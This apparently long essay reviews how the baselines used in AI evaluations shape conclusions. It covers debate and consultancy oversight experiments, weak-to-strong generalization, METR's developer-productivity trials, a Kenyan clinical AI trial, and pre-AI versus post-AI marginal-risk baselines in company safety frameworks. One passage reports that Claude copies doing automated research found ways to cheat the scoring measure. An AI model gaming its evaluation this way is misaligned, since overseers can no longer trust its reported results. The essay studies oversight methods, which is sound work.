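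This is a good defence of consultancy as a laboratory control, and Roger accepted it for research on improving debate, but it doesn't justify saying that debate beats the way people use AI now. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy. But outside the laboratory the model chooses its own answer and is usually right, so open consultancy is closer to ordinary use. Kenton and colleagues themselves called the 50/50 version a weak baseline.

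### People who know the AI is usually right

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested people against open consultancy and the AI alone. In their first study, 192 people each answered four questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, before and after questioning a GPT-3.5 model. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right on exactly three of each person's four.

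Talking to the model raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%, but the model alone was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better by always agreeing with it. The half of participants who also read the model's arguments for both answers scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others. The difference wasn't statistically significant overall, but the arguments did help people when the model was wrong.

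The researchers set the model's accuracy at 75%, and a different choice could have reversed the result. People answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's own answer was wrong, or 38%. Their overall score implies that they were right in about 82% of the other cases. If the model had been right on only half the questions and people had treated its advice the same way, they would have scored about 60%, 10 points more than the model. Under the same assumption, people outscore the model whenever it is right less than about 68% of the time. The 38% also overstates how well people overcame the model's wrong advice, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation.

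The second study gave 106 freelancers more time, better pay and access to the web. Each answered 48 questions after seeing GPT-4's answer and then researching for about 20 minutes.

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 75% |
| GPT-4's answer and web research | 74% |
| The same, with GPT-4's suggestions on what to check | 73% |
| Web research without AI (10 people) | 73% |

The AI's answer added almost nothing to web research, but the baseline is uncertain because it comes from only ten people, whose scores ranged from 50% to 90%. Web research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when they were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. If the person checking an AI already expects it to be right, extra time to check may only strengthen that belief.

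They also reanalysed a more hopeful experiment from 2022, in which Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people using a model did better than either people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. People may have answered what they already knew and accepted the model's answer to everything else. This strategy can beat either one alone without any skill at catching the model's errors, but its benefit will shrink as models learn what people know.

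### Experiments with newer models

Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a leading current model in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy. Two experiments from 2026 each had some of these features, one using open consultancy and the other using human judges.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution, and a second copy acted as a critic that could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. In the baseline, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

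The judge's score was its macro-F1, which averages how well it recognises right solutions and how well it recognises wrong ones. This stops a judge from scoring well by always agreeing with the proposer. If the proposer is right 74% of the time, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 74% but a macro-F1 of about 43%.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Strong model alone | Judge alone | Gain from debate (macro-F1 points) |
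|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 or +7.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 (not clear) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (not clear) |

The "alone" columns show the share of problems that each model solved by itself. The third row has two gains because the researchers tried two prompts for the judge. The simpler prompt raised the consultancy score and left the debate score almost unchanged, so half of the original gain came from a badly prompted baseline.

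Debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions. In those pairings, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within three points of the critic's own. Using the critic's verdict directly, which is the relevant AI-alone baseline here, would therefore have worked about as well. A review of the judges' written reasoning found that they usually checked the solution themselves rather than simply copying the critic, but the test doesn't show how they would respond to a critic that tried to mislead them. Rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable difference.

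In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about little-known science and technology. Claude Opus 4.5 was the debater and consultant. About half of the people began with a false belief about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. The baseline was each person's answer before the debate.

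| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | +16.3 points |
| Consultancy (50/50) | 51.3% | 48.8% | −2.5 points |

The debate group started 10 points lower, so more than half of the 19-point difference between the two groups' changes comes from their starting scores. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people. If those are the sizes, the 9-point difference in final scores has a standard error of about 8 points and could be due to chance. A group that starts at 41% would also gain about 9 points if its members switched to guessing at random. The rise within the debate group was statistically significant, but the evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker than the two changes suggest. Combining several people's verdicts by weighted vote did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

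Carro and colleagues' main results omit Opus 4.5's accuracy when answering the questions alone, but include that of weaker models, which served as judges in other trials. Before seeing any debate, GPT-5.2 was right 85% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 93%, while people were right only 58% of the time after seeing one. People were at a disadvantage because the researchers had made sure that half of them started with a false belief. Even so, someone who only wanted the right answers would have done much better by asking a model. Debate didn't consistently help the model judges either. It raised GPT-5.2's score to 90% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, though the drop could be due to chance.

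### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Developers could also let a strong model learn from imperfect supervision and hope it ends up better than its supervisor. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues tested this with a small model as the stand-in for the human supervisor. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the procedure in three steps.

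1. Train a small model on correct answers. Its score is the weak performance.
2. Have the small model label new examples, mistakes included, and train a large model on those labels. Its score is the result.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score is the ceiling.

The measure of success is

performance gap recovered = (result − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

The measure is 0% if the large model does no better than its supervisor and 100% if it does as well as it would after training on correct answers. Each end of the scale is set by a baseline model that researchers have to train well. In the invented example below, the large model always scores 75.

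| | Weak | Result | Ceiling | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models trained well | 60 | 75 | 90 | 50% |
| Ceiling under-trained | 60 | 75 | 80 | 75% |

A researcher who took less care over the ceiling would report a better method.

Burns and colleagues found that large models consistently outperformed their supervisors. On standard language tasks, the models recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest models often recovered more than half. But when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to RLHF, the models usually recovered only about 10%.

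The formula also doesn't always give a useful number. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) left some entries blank because the small model had beaten the supposed ceiling. Its ceilings on a test of grade-school mathematics were between 7% and 13% accuracy, so a model could recover the whole gap and still get most answers wrong. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) mainly reported plain accuracy, because differences in the share of the gap recovered weren't informative. The share can also be negative, because the large model sometimes does worse than its supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) found this in 11 of the 19 kinds of corrupted picture on which it tested image classifiers.

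The formula doesn't account for what the strong model could do before it was trained on the weak labels. If a good prompt alone would have brought it to 75 in the invented example, the labels added nothing, yet the gap recovered is still 50%. Researchers therefore also need to report the prompted strong model's score, for the same reason that tests of RLHF should include a prompted base model.

In April 2026, Anthropic used the measure to compare human and AI researchers. Two people spent seven days improving four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap between two small Qwen models. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days and recovered 97%. The copies worked 800 hours in total, while two people working eight-hour days for a week would work 112, so the human baseline probably reflected much less work. The copies could also submit their attempts to a scoring server,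 and Anthropic reported that they found unexpected ways to cheat the measure. According to The Decoder, the gains disappeared when Anthropic tried the approach on a production model.

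## Work and risk without AI

The no-AI baseline is what people would do with the tools they would otherwise have, such as a search engine, a reference book or a colleague's advice. A hospital considering an AI assistant needs to know whether its patients would do better than they do now, and a government worried about AI-assisted attacks needs to know whether AI makes attacks more likely. The no-AI baseline fits both decisions better than any other, but it is disappearing as people stop working without AI and companies build AI into ordinary tools. This makes it harder to set up than the unaided judge used to test oversight methods, which researchers can create whenever they need one by leaving out the debate.

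### METR's trials of programmers

METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, ran two randomised trials with experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects (METR, 2026). The programmers listed tasks they already planned to do. METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task, and the programmers recorded how long it took. The baseline was the programmers' normal work with every tool except AI.

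| Trial | Programmers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning programmers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new programmers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

In early 2025, AI made the work slower. The later estimates suggest that it made the work faster, but both intervals include zero.

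METR considers the later results unreliable, mainly because programmers no longer wanted to do the no-AI half of the trial. More refused to take part, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

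A trial can greatly understate the time AI saves if participants hold back the tasks that would benefit most. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI would cut six of them to 9.5 hours each and the other four to two hours each, a saving of 35% over all ten. If the programmer holds back those four, the trial will show a saving of only 5%.

Some programmers were also less likely to finish a task when METR didn't allow AI for it, and one finished none of those tasks. If the unfinished tasks were the ones that took longer, the average time without AI was too low. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR concluded that the true time savings were probably larger than its estimates.

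That conclusion assumes that programmers know which tasks AI speeds up, but in the first trial they believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Their predictions in the second trial seem to have been more useful. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 12% speed-up on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. The data include only tasks that programmers were willing to submit, so the gains on the withheld tasks are unknown.

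### Substitutes for a group without AI

METR has since tried several other ways to estimate what people would do without AI. From February to April 2026, it surveyed 349 technical workers. Their median estimates were that AI had made their work three times as fast and 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question (METR, 2026). They also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, although METR's first trial was finding a slowdown at about that time. The two groups and the two measures differ, so both results could be right. But METR is cautious about the survey because the programmers in its first trial had overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who knew about that result, reported the smallest gains of any group surveyed. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions.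 METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

The difference between speed and value comes from an ambiguity in the baseline. AI changes which tasks people choose, so "the same work without AI" can mean the tasks they used to do or the tasks they do now. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents and half making changes to a program. Without AI, each document or program change takes an hour. With AI, a document still takes an hour, but a program change takes half an hour.

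| Work compared | Time without AI | Time with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old workload: 4 documents and 4 changes | 8 hours | 6 hours | 33% |
| New workload: 4 documents and 8 changes | 12 hours | 8 hours | 50% |

The gain in value should lie between these two figures. If the value of a day's work is the square root of the number of documents times the number of program changes, it rises by 41%. The range widens as AI gets better at one of the tasks. If a program change used to take five hours and now takes one, the two figures become 67% and 200%, and the gain in value becomes 124%.

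With AI, people also start doing things that weren't worth the effort before, such as building an interactive chart that nobody really needs, which METR calls Cadillac tasks. The hours these tasks would have taken by hand greatly overstate their value, which is one reason to treat estimates based on people's sessions with AI as upper limits. METR's *Notes* lists one such estimate from February 2026, based on 5,305 transcripts of METR technical staff working with the coding agent Claude Code.

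A company can also use its own past as the baseline. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose conclusions some colleagues dispute, worked out what this might mean for research as a whole. If researchers used to spend a share β of their time on code, and their output of code has grown by a factor M, then a standard economic model gives

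gain in a researcher's total output = M^β

With M at 8 and β at one half, the gain is about 2.8 times. But AI may write more lines to do the same job. In METR's first trial, programmers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines. If Anthropic's code has become 1.8 times as long for the same function, the increase in code after adjusting for length is about 4.4 times, and the researcher's gain falls to around 2. Researchers may also be producing code that adds little to their research. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study in which programmers with AI wrote much more code than those without it but did not release proportionately more new software.

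Anthropic itself gave a lower estimate in April 2026, saying that AI was well short of doubling the company's overall pace of progress. Kwa thinks the two estimates probably measure different things, because progress also depends on computing power. Under one formula Kwa cites, a 2.8-fold gain per researcher would speed up overall progress only about 1.8-fold.

METR then spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic from the inside. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Anthropic's staff were probably already getting some help from AI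 before the acceleration, so the previous pace isn't a true no-AI baseline. Outsiders also can't check the estimate properly because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

METR's newest experiment, reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), had no group without AI. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that trains a model, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

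This design avoids two of the earlier problems, because participants can't hold back tasks and don't have to work without AI. But it measures only what the newer model adds to the older one. If Opus 4.6 already makes people 1.5 times as fast as they would be without AI (an invented figure), Fable 5 makes them about 2.7 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 gives them no advantage, Fable 5 makes them 1.8 times as fast. The pilot can't distinguish between these cases. It also covers only one task, which may suit AI unusually well.

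### The same baseline with different outcomes

Researchers can still easily form a no-AI group in workplaces that are only starting to use AI. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics owned by the company Penda Health. Patients there saw clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and do much of the work that doctors do elsewhere. The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without an assistant based on GPT-4o, which read each officer's notes during the visit and displayed advice with a green, yellow or red signal. Officers in the no-AI group used the same records system with the assistant switched off, and could consult their usual sources of information.

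The trial enrolled 9,691 patients. Its main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Doctors who didn't know which group a patient belonged to judged each case. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (interval 0.55 to 1.08), where a ratio below 1 favours AI. The raw rates slightly favour care without AI and the adjusted ratio favours AI, but neither result shows a clear difference.

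The adjustment changes the baseline. The raw rates compare all patients treated with AI to all those treated without it, while the adjusted ratio accounts for the clinic and officer that treated them. The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic treated 23% of the AI patients and 9% of the others, while another treated 2% and 13%. If failures were more common in clinics where more of the patients were in the AI group, the raw rates would make AI look worse than it was. The estimate favoured AI in 14 of the 16 clinics. Overall, Agweyu and colleagues estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

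An earlier study of about 40,000 visits in the same network tested an almost identical tool and found fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment. That study also compared the tool with ordinary care at Penda, so the baseline is unlikely to explain why the earlier result looks better. The studies measured different outcomes, and results within the newer trial also varied by outcome.

| Outcome in the newer trial | AI group compared with control group | 95% interval |
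|---|---|---|
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | Odds ratio 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | Odds ratio 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
| Treatment failure (lower is better) | Odds ratio 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |
| High patient satisfaction | Odds ratio 1.02 | 0.70 to 1.49 |
| Spending on antibiotics per patient | $0.15 less | $0.04 to $0.25 less |

The first two rows come from doctors' reviews of the written records. Officers could copy the assistant's text into their notes, so better notes may partly reflect the assistant's writing, even where the care was the same.

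Real improvements in care could also have little effect on treatment failures, because many errors do no harm within two weeks. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 visits include an error and that 5% of errors lead to treatment failure (invented figures). A tool that prevents 15% of errors would prevent 30 errors per 1,000 visits but only 1.5 failures. Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures from 2% to 1%, so it couldn't have detected such a small effect. The two studies are therefore compatible, and they provide good evidence that the tool makes records more thorough but only weak evidence that it reduces treatment failures.

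The baseline may still have limited the gain. Penda already audits its officers' work and gives them feedback, so the same tool might help more in clinics with less supervision. The officers also made limited use of the advice, much like the kidney specialists in an earlier trial. Doctors reviewed 1,000 cases in which the assistant had shown a red signal and judged 92% of its advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The officers had fully followed it in only about 20% of those cases.

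### Internet-only control groups

Studies of dangerous uses of AI often let the control group use the internet, because a person planning harm would have it too. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the largest in-person trial of this kind in biology, which took place in 2025. The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to carry out a series of procedures. Half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use leading AI models. The main measure was whether participants completed all the core tasks, which roughly four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet-only group (6.6%) did. With so few successes in either group, even a large difference would have been hard to detect.

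The trial's 2026 paper, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, also pooled results from individual tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made no difference or more than doubled the success rate. The trial tested models from mid-2025, and newer models could help more.

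The internet-only group was useful in itself. As METR (2026) points out, experts had disagreed about how much novices could do without AI, and the trial measured this. Such a group may be harder to arrange in later studies because search engines now display AI-written answers.

### Marginal risk before and after AI

Companies and governments use the same kind of comparison to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. They estimate its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what people could already do without it. The estimate depends on whether "without it" means without any modern AI or only without this model. In 2025, *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* named the two baselines. A pre-AI baseline assumes a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models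 already available.

pre-AI marginal risk = risk with the new model − risk without modern AI

post-AI marginal risk = risk with the new model − risk with existing models

Evaluators have to estimate the pre-AI level of risk, and they can't rerun history to check it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) bases its estimate on the past frequency of similar events, case studies and expert judgement. This works for cyberattacks, which existed before AI, but not in the same way for loss of control of an AI system, because there is no history of such events without AI.

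The choice of baseline matters most over a series of releases. In the invented example below, there are 100 serious incidents a year before modern AI, and each new model raises the number by 10%.

| Models released | Incidents a year | Increase over existing models | Increase over the pre-AI level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | — | — |
| 1 | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 121 | 10% | 21% |
| 3 | 133 | 10% | 33% |
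| 4 | 146 | 10% | 46% |
| 5 | 161 | 10% | 61% |
| 6 | 177 | 10% | 77% |
| 7 | 195 | 10% | 95% |

A rule that let each model add up to 15% to the existing risk would allow all seven, and the risk would nearly double. A rule that limited the total increase to 50% over the pre-AI level would block the fifth. The seven models could come from seven companies, each of which could truthfully say it had added only a little. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of this kind of exponential growth if developers use existing models as the baseline.

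The first and seventh models in the table both increase incidents by 10%, but the first causes ten extra incidents a year and the seventh causes 18. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends expressing marginal risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

### When rivals' releases change a company's safeguards

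Many AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they will apply if a model has them. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) counted 13 organisations with such a framework in October 2025. At least six of them compared their models with rivals' models, or used wording that might allow this.

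| Company | What its framework said in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of ability without equivalent ones. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. |
| OpenAI | It could adjust its safeguards if it confirmed that a rival lacked comparable ones and judged that overall risk wouldn't rise meaningfully. It would announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. |
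| Google DeepMind | It might adjust its security if a model was no more capable, in any meaningful way, than public models with weaker security. |
| Meta | A model reached the critical level only if a catastrophic scenario would not happen without that particular model. |
| Microsoft | It considered what a model added to available tools, including models with downloadable weights. |
| Amazon | It considered what a model added to public research and existing tools, such as internet search. |

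Amazon's wording could support either baseline, depending on whether "existing tools" includes other AI models. More seriously, under Meta's definition, once any company has released a model that makes an attack possible, a second model with the same ability may never reach the critical level, because the attack could happen without it. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who gets cancer after working at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have caused it. Each mine's operator could argue that its failure to protect the worker made no difference, but some courts would hold all five liable.

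Anthropic's clause had also become broader. Its first framework, from 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with the government. The 2024 version dropped that condition.

There is a good case for the post-AI baseline. If anyone can already download an equally dangerous model, withholding a new one denies its benefits to honest users without stopping many attackers. Strict safeguards also cost money and sometimes block legitimate requests, and if they drive customers from a careful company to a careless one, the world may become less safe. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that safety frameworks are especially valuable where a model adds risk rather than only matching existing tools. The post-AI baseline is also easier to measure, because researchers can test a new model against an existing one, while people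 who work without AI are becoming hard to recruit.

The argument is strongest for misuse by a determined attacker who knows about the other model, can easily switch to it and would gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues doubt that these conditions usually hold. For example, an attacker may have heard of only the best-known products, or may combine two models that are good at different things.

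The argument is weaker still for accidents. If a company's chatbot gives harmful health advice to one user in 10,000, a second company that lowers its safeguards to the same level exposes its own users to the same risk, and more people are harmed. Similarly, if two models each carry an independent 1% chance of loss of control, the chance of losing control of at least one is almost 2%.

A company also has to establish that its rival is less careful, which requires knowing what the rival's model can do and how well the rival's safeguards work. Williams and colleagues point out that companies may keep details of their safeguards private and may test their models in ways that aren't comparable. Joint tests, such as those that OpenAI and Anthropic ran in 2025, could help. Companies are sometimes unsure even about their own models. In 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections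 before it had determined whether the model needed them. Erring towards caution is somewhat inconvenient for a company, but a company that wrongly believes its rival is careless could remove safeguards that were working.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI law, also uses other models as baselines. Williams and colleagues think the code allows companies to compare their models with openly available ones when deciding how well to protect a model from theft, but find it less clear whether they can do so for other safeguards. If a new model poses no materially greater risk of a particular kind than a reference model, it counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the code, and the developer can do less outside testing for that risk. Small increases in risk could accumulate over many releases if the reference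 model changed with each one, which a fixed reference would prevent.

European transport regulation has a stricter version of the idea. The principle, known by its French initials, GAMAB, requires a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing one. All seven models in the invented example would fail that test, because each adds risk. Even this rule wouldn't cap total harm if the number of users kept growing.

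A company can use the post-AI baseline to estimate what a release would change and the pre-AI baseline to judge whether the total risk has become unacceptable. That judgement is hard to act on because no single company controls the total. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptable. Williams and colleagues think a gradual rise is more likely to go unnoticed if no regulator or other body monitors the total.
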